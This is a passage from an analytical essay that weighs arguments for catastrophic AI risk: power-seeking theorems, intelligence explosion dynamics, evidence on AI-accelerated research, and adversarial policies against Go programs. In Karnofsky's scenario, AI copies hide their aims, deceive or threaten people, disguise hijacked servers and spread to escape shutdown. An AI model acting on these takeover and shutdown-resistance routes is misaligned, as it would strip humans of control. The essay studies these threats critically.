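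One agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so meek that they would accept whatever toppings anyone suggested. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, because one can be sure of getting its way only if the others cannot prevent it.

### What the agent gives up

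In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that random goals would make an AI seek power at all. He distinguishes what would be useful to have from what would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one, because they would rather spend the time on something else and would probably fail. We can't assume that seeking power would have fewer downsides for a superintelligence, because what counts as a downside depends on what the agent wants, and we are supposed to know nothing about that.

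Gallow also objects that if "power" means an ability to pursue one's ends that comes with no downside, then power is useful only in a trivial sense. Birthday candles that came with no downside would be useful in the same sense. Tarsney replies that the results about inclusion and interiority are elementary but not empty, because an agent that benefits from interiority will accept some loss or risk to gain it, and because a single definition covers survival, information and perhaps money.

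The deeper disagreement is about what agents can care about. Tarsney's model lets different routes lead to the same outcome, so in the garden example an orchard counts as the same outcome however the agent became able to plant it. Gallow thinks a realistic model must also let the agent care about the route. For example, an AI that loves calculating the digits of pi might not want to stop in order to conquer anyone. Once the route counts as part of the outcome, no two actions can lead to the same outcome, so neither action's lotteries can include the other's. Gallow proves that in a single choice between two actions, random desires are then exactly as likely to favour one as the other.

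Tarsney anticipates part of this objection. If agents may dislike seeking power for its own sake, we can never be practically certain that they will seek it. But if we know nothing about their goals, they are just as likely to enjoy seeking power as to dislike it, so they might still be more likely than not to choose the stronger position.

Gallow finds that when an agent faces a series of choices, even random desires create some biases, including one towards keeping options open. If a different prize is on offer each day and the game ends when the agent takes one, the agent will probably not take the first, because it would have to prefer that prize to all the later ones. The same reasoning showed that shutdown was best only one time in *n* + 1.

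But keeping options open can be very different from staying alive. In another of Gallow's examples, an AI can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time it survives, it gets the same choice again. Because roulette leads to more choices, an AI with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option. Killing everyone might also reduce an AI's options, since many of the decisions we face come from dealing with other people.

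Gallow also finds biases towards actions that leave less to chance and, in many simple cases, towards keeping one's present desires. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require keeping one's goals. A bias may also be slight. For example, someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

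### From useful to catastrophic

Even an agent that reliably seeks some power may stop well short of disaster. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that writers often run together:

1. Power would help agents with a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
3. They would probably pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

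The case for catastrophe needs the third claim, but most arguments support only the first. Thorstad finds money useful for many things and hopes for a monthly salary, but would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Likewise, an AI might want power and still care too much about people to take control from them.

A common response is that developers will probably give AI the wrong goals. Thorstad accepts that goals will be imperfect, but points out that an AI would count as misaligned if it cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. A catastrophe requires an AI that gives far too little weight to human control, or has other goals that can outweigh it. As evidence against this kind of misalignment, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its only aim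 were to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is reassuring about what the model understands, but less reassuring about what a more capable system would do. As Turner's dissertation says in reply to a similar point, an AI may know what we want without being built to do it.

Thorstad has three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. The first is that it does not show that agents would try to disempower people. It implies that agents tend to avoid shutdown, which would matter a great deal if they were already trying to disempower people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would also gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad's objection is a fair criticism of the theorem as an argument for catastrophe. But resisting shutdown would still be dangerous in an AI with a moderately bad goal, because it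 could keep people from correcting that goal.

Another objection supposes that designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 91 states and there are nine others, a random goal favours Dreamland 91 percent of the time. So if we trust counting states to predict what agents would do, the danger is easy to remove. One could reply that a sensible agent would see all the dream states as much the same, but then counting states is a poor guide to what agents would do, and we should not have trusted it about shutdown either.

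Any argument that relies on counting faces this dilemma, but one that uses Tarsney's inclusion relation can avoid it. An agent that stays outside Dreamland and can enter later has all of Dreamland's lotteries and some others, however many kinds of sheep there are. This reply works only if the way in stays open and the agent does not mind arriving late, so Gallow's objection about routes applies here too.

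Thorstad's last objection is that agents act on the goals they have, not on shuffled versions of them. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would turn this person into a robber. Adding blackmail and murder as options makes most of the shuffled versions criminals, but the person is no more likely to have become one. Thorstad thinks the same is true of a superintelligence that learned its values from reasonably good, if imperfect, training.

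The best reply is that shuffling represents our ignorance, not the agent's psychology. If we had no idea how training shapes an AI's goals, we would have no reason to expect the harmless arrangement over the others. Turner and colleagues accept that we do have some idea, since designers try to choose good rewards, but they suspect it may be hard to specify rewards that avoid harmful power-seeking. Tarsney likewise doesn't claim that the goals of real AI will be close to random, and adds that even a 50 percent chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about. That probability would have to come from evidence about training, because the theorems take the spread of possible goals as given.

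The argument from instrumental convergence *weakens* on the test for arguments about risk. It does not need an optimal agent, since even one that chooses at random will usually end up in the larger group of outcomes, and it can assume nearly absolute power instead of absolute power. But to predict that a particular AI will try to take control from people, someone must also show that its training is likely to leave it with goals that permit this, and that its chance of success is high enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

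## How far could self-improving AI go?

An AI's chance of taking control from people depends partly on how far ahead of them it can get. I. J. Good expected his ultraintelligent machine to far surpass people through an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, a process researchers now call *recursive self-improvement*. In a passage that Gizmodo reprints, he concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

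### Good's argument and Anselm's

Good put the argument in two sentences. Spelled out, it has about five steps:

1. Suppose people build a machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine is a better designer than any person.
3. It can therefore design a machine better than any that people could design, and so better than itself.
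4. The same reasoning applies to the new machine and to each of its successors.
5. So there will be an intelligence explosion, which will leave people far behind.

Step 3 fails if the first machine is already as good as a machine can be, but the larger gap is between steps 4 and 5. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale, the second scores 50 points more, the third another 25, the fourth another 12.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 200. Whether there is an explosion depends on how large the improvements are and how long each one takes, and Good's argument has no premise about either.

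In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compares Good's argument with a proof of God's existence by Anselm of Canterbury. In the eleventh century, Anselm defined God as the greatest being we can imagine. He argued that a God that doesn't exist would be less great than one that does, so God must exist. Critics reply that defining a being can't bring it into existence, and Chiang thinks Good, who also begins with a definition, makes the same mistake.

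Chiang's comparison of Good's argument to Anselm's is partly unfair. Anselm concluded that God exists, whereas Good concluded only that *if* people build an ultraintelligent machine, better ones will follow. Good's definition also requires the machine only to be better than people, not to be the greatest possible anything. But Chiang has a point about Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The definition guarantees only that the machine designs better than a person does, and Good offered no evidence that there are large improvements left to find or that the machine can find them quickly.

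Chiang offers some evidence that raising intelligence is hard. Even very clever people don't know how to raise somebody's IQ from 70 to 100, or how to make an animal more intelligent. If raising intelligence were like solving mathematical puzzles, we would expect somebody to have solved the easy ones by now. But this is mainly evidence about brains, which nobody can copy, rewrite or run again from the start. Engineers can do all of these things with software, and they have made AI more capable year after year.

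Chiang also thinks that self-improvement happens in whole civilizations, not in individuals. That may be right, but Good's argument doesn't require a single machine that rewrites itself. It could also apply to a company full of AI systems, together with its human staff and the factories that supply its chips. Chiang does not claim to have proved an explosion impossible, only that we lack a good reason to believe in one. Such a reason would have to include some account of how fast improvement would happen.

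### When growth becomes explosive

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts with a simple equation that many people have used to model self-improvement. If *A* is an AI's capability, then

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

The left side is how fast capability rises, *k* is a constant, and *r* describes the returns to being more capable. When *r* = 1, returns are constant, so an AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast. Capability then doubles at regular intervals, which is exponential growth. When *r* is between 0 and 1, growth is slower than exponential.

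When *r* is greater than 1, returns are rising, and capability reaches infinity on a definite date. For example, if *k* = 1, *r* = 2 and *A* starts at 1, then *A* = 1/(1 − *t*). Capability is 2 after half a year, 10 after 0.9 years and 100 after 0.99 years, and it exceeds any given number before the year ends.

Economists have studied what determines *r*. In the model Ord discusses, AI does all the research and *A* measures efficiency, or how much AI labour a fixed stock of chips can supply. Doubling *A* is then like doubling the number of researchers. But researchers get in each other's way, so their output rises only by a factor of 2^λ, where λ is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find, so the next doubling of efficiency takes 2^β times as much work. Together these effects give *r* = 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, then *r* is 1.2 and there is an explosion. If β is 0.9 instead, *r*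 is 0.8 and progress gradually slows. Ord notes that this is a model of exploding labour, in which the number of researchers keeps growing but none of them becomes more intelligent.

Hardly anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Something gets in the way first, and the usual way to represent it is an extra term that starts small:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA* − *kA*²/*M*

When *A* is a hundredth of *M*, the extra term slows growth by 1 percent. When *A* is half of *M*, the term slows growth by 50 percent, and when *A* reaches *M*, growth stops. The result is an S-curve, which looks like an exponential until it begins to bend. A similar term also bends the curve that was heading for infinity.

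### The infinity doesn't matter

Suppose an AI's first doubling in capability takes a year and each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + … = 1/(1 − 0.7) years, or about 3.33 years.

| Doublings | Total gain | Time since the start | Length of the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 5 | 32 | 2.77 years | 88 days |
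| 10 | 1,024 | 3.24 years | 15 days |
| 20 | about 1 million | 3.33 years | 10 hours |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 3.33 years | 15 billionths of a second |

The last row is absurd, because light travels less than five metres in that time and nothing could design, build and test a new AI so quickly. But the worry about superintelligence doesn't depend on the bottom two rows. If the process stops after ten doublings, the AI is still 1,024 times as capable as it was, after 3.24 years. If every doubling took a year, as the first did, the same gain would take ten years, and people would have much longer to react. So the argument depends on the doubling time shrinking, even if capability never becomes infinite.

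Ord reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Equations like the ones above treat improvement as continuous, but real AI improves in steps, because each system must be finished before it can help build the next. Ord calls the length of a step the *generation time*. If generation times can never fall below some minimum, only finitely many generations fit before any given date, so capability cannot reach infinity by then, however large each improvement is. Even generation times of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would not shrink fast enough to change this, because their sum grows without limit.

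Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to nearly zero. Replacing the machines that print computer chips takes decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but the gains are limited if the model stays the same.

A minimum time per generation removes the infinity, but a short minimum barely slows progress. If each generation in the example doubles capability and none can take less than a month, ten doublings take 3.31 years instead of 3.24. A six-month minimum causes a real delay, raising the total to 5.7 years. Ord guesses that growth in an explosion would speed up as AI takes over research from people, continue as a very fast but steady exponential, and finally level off. Ord adds that danger doesn't require an unusual curve. If AI made research ten times as fast and the gain never compounded,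 each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress.

Good's argument therefore *weakens* under the test for arguments about risk. It doesn't depend on a most intelligent machine or endless growth, but it shows that AI would leave people far behind only if returns stay high and generation times stay short for long enough. Whether they would is an empirical question, and people have begun to collect evidence on it.

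### How high is the ceiling?

An intelligence explosion could stop long before it reached the limits of intelligence itself. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer, and the best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible program. The AI might also lack data about things nobody has written down. According to Ord, discussions of self-improvement sometimes take for granted that an explosion would reach the limits of intelligence, and then describe the result as if it were omniscient or perfectly rational.

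Whether intelligence has an upper limit depends on how one measures it. Marcus Hutter, who defined AIXI, discusses this in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), which also distinguishes an explosion of intelligence from an explosion of speed alone. On the Legg-Hutter measure, the upper limit is AIXI's score, which machines could approach indefinitely in smaller and smaller steps.

Whether a measure of AI ability has a ceiling or grows towards infinity tells us less than it seems to about what the AI could do. Ord gives the example of an AI that gradually stops making mistakes. If it fails at one task in a hundred, then one in a thousand, then one in a million, its reliability rises from 99 percent towards 100 and can go no higher. The same AI's average number of tasks between failures rises from a hundred to a thousand to a million and on towards infinity. Enormous practical gains can therefore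 look small on a scale with a ceiling, and a measure may go to infinity only because the AI has become perfect at something fairly ordinary.

Physics sets limits that don't depend on how anyone measures intelligence. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat. Hans Bremermann used quantum mechanics and Einstein's relation between mass and energy to calculate how fast a given mass could process information. Jacob Bekenstein found the most information that an object of a given size and energy could contain. The table compares their limits with current equipment, including Nvidia's H100, an AI chip announced in 2022.

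| Limit | Value | Equipment in use |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer: energy to erase a bit at room temperature | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules | H100: about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per arithmetic operation |
| Bremermann: bits processed per second by one kilogram | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ | H100: very roughly 10¹⁶ |
| Bekenstein: bits in a one-kilogram ball 20 centimetres across | 2.6 × 10⁴² | Large solid-state drive: about 10¹⁵ |

The second and third limits have little practical relevance, because they apply to matter in states that no engineer could control. Landauer's limit is more useful. An H100 uses about 240 million times the minimum energy on each operation. Some of that gap can't be closed on an ordinary chip, because a single multiplication erases a great many bits. But even if only a factor of 100,000 were left, efficiency could still double sixteen times. Cooling the computer lowers the limit, and a computer that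 never erased anything could in principle avoid it.

The speed of light is a more immediate limit. Light travels 10 centimetres in one cycle of a processor that runs at three billion cycles a second. A signal to the other side of the Earth takes at least 67 thousandths of a second, or 200 million cycles, so a mind spread across the planet would have to do most of its thinking locally. Ord points out that expansion into space would also be slow compared with an intelligence explosion. The Sun is one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and the volume anyone can reach grows only as the cube of travel time.

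None of these limits comes close to ruling out a 1,024-fold gain. If an explosion stops at a modest level, the cause will be a more practical obstacle.

### Will improvements get too hard to find?

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish feedback loops by what the AI improves: its software, the design of its chips, or the number of chips that factories produce. The software loop could start first because it doesn't require building anything. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate how far it would go once AI had automated AI research. They gave it about a 60 percent chance of producing more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of producing more than ten. Those gains would be large and possibly dangerous, but far from infinite.

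Thorstad, who doubts that AI would seek catastrophic amounts of power, also doubts that growth of this kind would last, partly because people find the easy ideas first. The number of components on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for decades (Moore's law), but the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that each doubling needed 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That is strong evidence that β is well above zero, but it doesn't settle whether growth would last, because λ matters too and because a company can copy an AI researcher far more quickly than a university can train a human one.

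Another of Thorstad's reasons is that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only steady gains in performance, for example in chess. Ord's discussion of chess ratings greatly weakens this reason. The Elo scale is logarithmic, so a player who gains 400 points has ten times the odds of beating any given opponent. Steady progress in Elo points is therefore exponential progress in odds, and it is hard to say which is the true measure of skill at chess.

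The objection I find hardest to answer on Good's behalf is about bottlenecks.

If AI did nine-tenths of research work instantly and the remaining tenth continued at its old speed, research would be only ten times as fast, however clever the AI became. Training runs and experiments that need scarce chips are obvious candidates for the slow tenth.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Much of the evidence on this dates from October and November 2026 and comes from inside a few companies. Staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively guessed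 that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge this.

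A single doubling of speed is also not yet an explosion. In the worked example, it would be like cutting the doubling time from a year to six months and keeping it there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump followed by progress at the old rate, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

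In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if METR's assessment is right. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Capability depends on better software and more computing power for training. If only the software sped up, it must have improved two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress. Better software depends on researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of the improvement, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

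Cotra takes this as a sign that superintelligence could be very close, perhaps within a year on a naive extrapolation. But the same calculation also supports Thorstad's argument. If ten times the labour only doubled the rate of progress, then returns are diminishing steeply, and the next doubling may need far more than another tenfold increase. AI might well supply that much labour. The outcome depends on whether AI labour grows faster than the difficulty of the work, and one year of data from one company isn't enough to tell.

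METR's other November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), measures what AI can do rather than how fast companies improve it. It estimates models' *time horizons*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with 50% success. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software, the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and the best public models reach 27 hours. Because the doubling time is constant, this is ordinary exponential growth, but it is very fast. At that rate ten doublings take three years, slightly less than in the example where doublings kept getting shorter.

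But a time horizon is one of the measures that Ord warns about, since it could become infinite just because AI was perfectly reliable at a fairly narrow range of computer work. AI did much worse when METR set tasks that call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If choosing what to work on needs the same sort of judgment, it could be the slow tenth. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a similar gap in companies' own data. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the length extrapolated from benchmarks is 33 times the length seen in real work at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google.

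Google DeepMind's findings differed from Anthropic's. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Yet by late November, the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality and release pace of its latest models, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026).

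The situation may have changed in those six weeks, during which Google released three more models. But the two statements are compatible even if nothing changed. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more and more research labour to keep progress steady, and AI could be supplying that labour without progress on the index accelerating.

Ord doubts that measurements like these can ever settle the matter in advance, because poor returns over one stretch of progress can be made up later, and good returns may not last. Ord still suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, which would have to keep falling, especially for the two main stages of training.

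## Takeover by many AI systems of roughly human ability

If self-improvement stalls early, AI may never become much better than skilled people at most things. Some arguments for risk would still apply, because they depend on how many AI systems there are or how much people rely on them.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, asks whether AI systems working together could defeat humanity, meaning that they would kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He sets aside why AI would want to do this. His argument doesn't require superintelligence, because each system only has to do what a person could do while working remotely from a computer.

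### How many copies?

Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever has just trained a human-level AI also has enough computers to run a great many copies. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. On those figures, the computing power used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could equally run about 300 million copies for a year. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

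Both numbers are guesses about an AI built around 2036. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, far fewer than 10³⁰. By Karnofsky's method, that much computing power would run only about 160,000 copies for a year. But the computing power used in training has been growing about fivefold each year. At that rate, a training run would reach 10³⁰ operations less than five years after Grok 4's.

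Another estimate starts from chips that already exist. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. Someone who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces about 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI's output would match the thinking of about 80 million people. But GPT-5 typically needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to complete a working day's worth of software tasks, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimates 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

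That estimate covers only the chips OpenAI used to run models, which were equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives totals for five leading developers at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world total at around 20 million. If every other chip could do as much work as those 480,000, the numbers would be as follows.

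| Chips used | H100 equivalents | Human-equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | 480,000 | 7 million |
| All of OpenAI's chips, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 25 million |
| Five leading developers, end of 2025 | 6.1 million | 89 million |
| The whole world | about 20 million | about 290 million |

The last figure happens to be close to Karnofsky's but is very uncertain. Scaling up Epoch AI's interval in the same way gives a range from 17 million to more than 12 billion. If a human-level AI instead needed 10¹⁵ operations per second, a common estimate for the human brain, the world's chips could run only about 5 million copies. Epoch AI's estimate also covers only tasks that AI can already do, and a system that could fully replace a person might need more computing power. Even 5 million copies would be more than twice the staff of the world's largest employer.

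### What the copies would still need

A population of 290 million copies would be only about 6 percent as large as the world's working-age population, and it would start without an army. To take over, the copies would have to pursue the same goal, coordinate without alarming anyone, and find computers to run on that people could not switch off.

Copies of one model might all have the same goals and still be rivals, for example if each wants its own user to win a lawsuit and their users are on opposing sides. The last row of the table also includes chips that run models from many companies. Critics argue that AI controlled by many companies and governments would create a balance of power. Karnofsky replies that this would not protect people if the AI systems on every side preferred to cooperate with one another. That is true, but the assumption that they would prefer to cooperate is the one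 that most needs support. The theorems about power-seeking do not support it, since two agents that both want power may want to take it from each other.

On coordination, Karnofsky expects hostile AI systems to behave well until they have a real chance of taking over, as rebels mostly avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. There might be scattered incidents first, but he doubts they would stop the world from using AI.

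The copies would also need a headquarters. They could recruit people through promises, threats or deception to rent servers and buy property. They could also exploit flaws in a company's security to make its servers appear to be doing ordinary work. If people already used AI to operate drones and other weapons, the copies might be able to defend territory.

Karnofsky thinks a huge population of AI systems could fit into a relatively small space, perhaps underground. Their electricity use would be hard to hide, though. OpenAI's chips had a capacity of about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or roughly 75 watts for each worker in the table. At that rate, a million workers would need 75 megawatts, as much as about 60,000 American homes. But a human ally could run the site openly as an ordinary data centre, and the computing needed for a given piece of work is falling quickly.

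Running only a few human-level systems might not remove the danger either, because the world would still be full of computers that could run more of them. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who compares these computers to "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped AI could copy itself onto a few hacked servers, then make money and rent the other computers it needed.

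Karnofsky's argument *stands* under the test for arguments about risk. It relies on a finite level of ability, that of a skilled remote worker, and would be unaffected if no AI ever exceeded that level. But its conclusion is only that AI could defeat humanity if enough systems tried together, and expecting them to try requires a separate argument.

### Cheaper attacks in 2026

Criminals are already doing harm with AI that makes ordinary work cheaper. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to other models. Their attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and the agency thought good security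 practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

Suppose one organisation in a thousand has not fixed a well-known flaw. A criminal who can attack ten organisations a week will take about two years, on average, to find one. With AI that attacks 10,000 a week, the same criminal will find about ten every week without learning anything new about computers.

These attacks support part of Karnofsky's argument, that large numbers can make up for a lack of exceptional skill. But people chose the targets and kept the proceeds, so the attacks are not evidence that AI systems would unite against people.

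### Losing influence without a fight

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe in which no AI has to rebel. They think that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But these systems also need people to do the work. We rarely notice how much this protects us, because they have never been able to manage without us. The argument runs roughly as follows:

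1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human work and thought.
2. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role.
3. Companies and governments that keep relying on people fall behind those that switch to AI.
4. Society's institutions therefore depend less on people, and have less incentive to serve them.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion.
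6. People eventually lose the ability to reverse any of this, and perhaps even to obtain what they need to live.

People might feel better off for much of this time. Workers in the United States receive about 60 percent of national income. If their total pay doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, they would be richer, but their share would fall to 1.2 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. The disempowerment would become absolute if businesses run by AI outbid people for land, energy and raw materials.

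They make a similar argument about governments, which built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would need its citizens much less. Culture has had the same kind of safeguard. An ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them, but one that spread among AI systems could survive without any human followers.

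The main question is how much of people's protection comes from the state needing their work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway remained a democracy after oil began to pay for much of its public spending. These cases suggest that votes and laws can protect people whose work the state does not need. But pensioners have working relatives, and Norway still needed Norwegians to run the country. No state has yet been able to replace nearly all its workers, officials and soldiers at once, so these examples cannot show whether votes and laws would still protect people if AI systems made that possible.

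Step 2 requires a higher level of ability than today's AI has. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped when AI could do only half of all jobs, people might move into the other half, as workers did after earlier inventions. But the argument also passes the test, because being better or cheaper than people at almost everything is a finite level of ability. It assumes less about AI's goals than Karnofsky's does. Every system could do exactly what its owner wanted while people as a whole lost control, so Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough.

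### Harm from AI that is worse than people

titotal, the physicist who doubted that an AI could find general relativity in a falling apple, has imagined a disaster that requires even less ability. In this story, a company called Vastum buys an architecture firm, dismisses 99 percent of the architects and lets customers design buildings with a chatbot. The pictures look impressive, but one block of flats has no boiler room and gets unbearably hot in summer. The developer makes a profit anyway, because the design was so cheap and the tenants have nowhere else to go. Other professions go the same way, until too few experts are left to correct the AI's mistakes. Finally, an official asks a chatbot whether it is safe to connect a new warning system to the country's nuclear weapons. It gives repeated assurances that nothing can go wrong. The system then mistakes some balloons for missiles and starts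 a nuclear war.

titotal considers the story very unlikely, partly because it requires a small group of company owners to gain enough power to ignore the public. But the AI in it needs no hostile goals and no great intelligence. It only has to seem competent to people who cannot judge its work. Improving the AI would not necessarily remove the danger, because people might come to trust it even faster than it improved. The scenario therefore involves no maximal capability, and it would be less likely, if anything, with an AI that could do everything well.

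### What a queen is worth

In any conflict with AI, people would start with nearly all the weapons, factories and power stations. How much an AI's greater skill could make up for this disadvantage depends on the conflict, but chess is one case where we can measure it. Chess programs are far better than any human, and they can give a human opponent *odds* by starting without some of their pieces.

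Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes two challenges. In the first, a chess program played without its queen, the strongest piece, against people who gave up only a knight. The first strong titled player to outscore it over 30 games in a row would win $300. When players had three minutes for all their moves, the program scored more than 86 percent in about 300 games, mostly against international masters. The organisers then gave players an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best players of fast chess, came out ahead, by 20 to 14.

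Hikaru Nakamura, another of the world's best fast players, fared worse with a smaller advantage. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura lost 14–2 to a program that started without a knight and 9.5–4.5 to one that started without a rook.

People do much better when they have time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports on games in which each player had 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds per move. Starting without a rook, the program won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents who ranged from good club players to an international master. Everyone who beat it played with at least 97 percent accuracy, as judged by another chess program. But it performed about 600 rating points worse than in fast games, which cuts the odds of beating a given opponent by a factor of about 30. The report estimates that in slow games an international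 master would be an even match for the program without a rook, and a strong grandmaster for the program without a knight. A post quoted in Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) records that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin led the knightless program 4–3 with one game left in a slow match in January 2025.

So skill can make up for a large disadvantage, but only up to a point, and it matters less when the weaker player has plenty of time to think. Even a perfect player could not win with only a king, because a lone king cannot give checkmate.

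Chess is only a rough guide to a real conflict. People playing chess cannot ask thousands of others for help, add more pieces or unplug their opponent, and the program cannot invent a new weapon or bribe someone on the other side. Both players also see the whole board, whereas people might not notice that a takeover had begun, in which case having time to think would not help them.

### Beating a superhuman player by playing badly

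A highly skilled system can also have simple weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human. The attacker practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so it became good at exploiting that opponent and at little else. Training it took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

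The attacking program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, yet it loses to amateurs. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring, a threat that people easily anticipate. Giving KataGo more time to search helped only somewhat, and it still lost 72 percent of its games when it examined 10 million positions before each move. The trick also worked against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

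KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the trick to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The retrained program coped well with the original attacker, but a new attacker using a larger ring beat the May 2024 version in 56 percent of games, even when KataGo searched extensively. The second defence was to train a program through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, then won 81 percent of its games at a moderate level of search. The third defence was to build a Go program around a different kind of neural network, but this program was vulnerable to the same trick.

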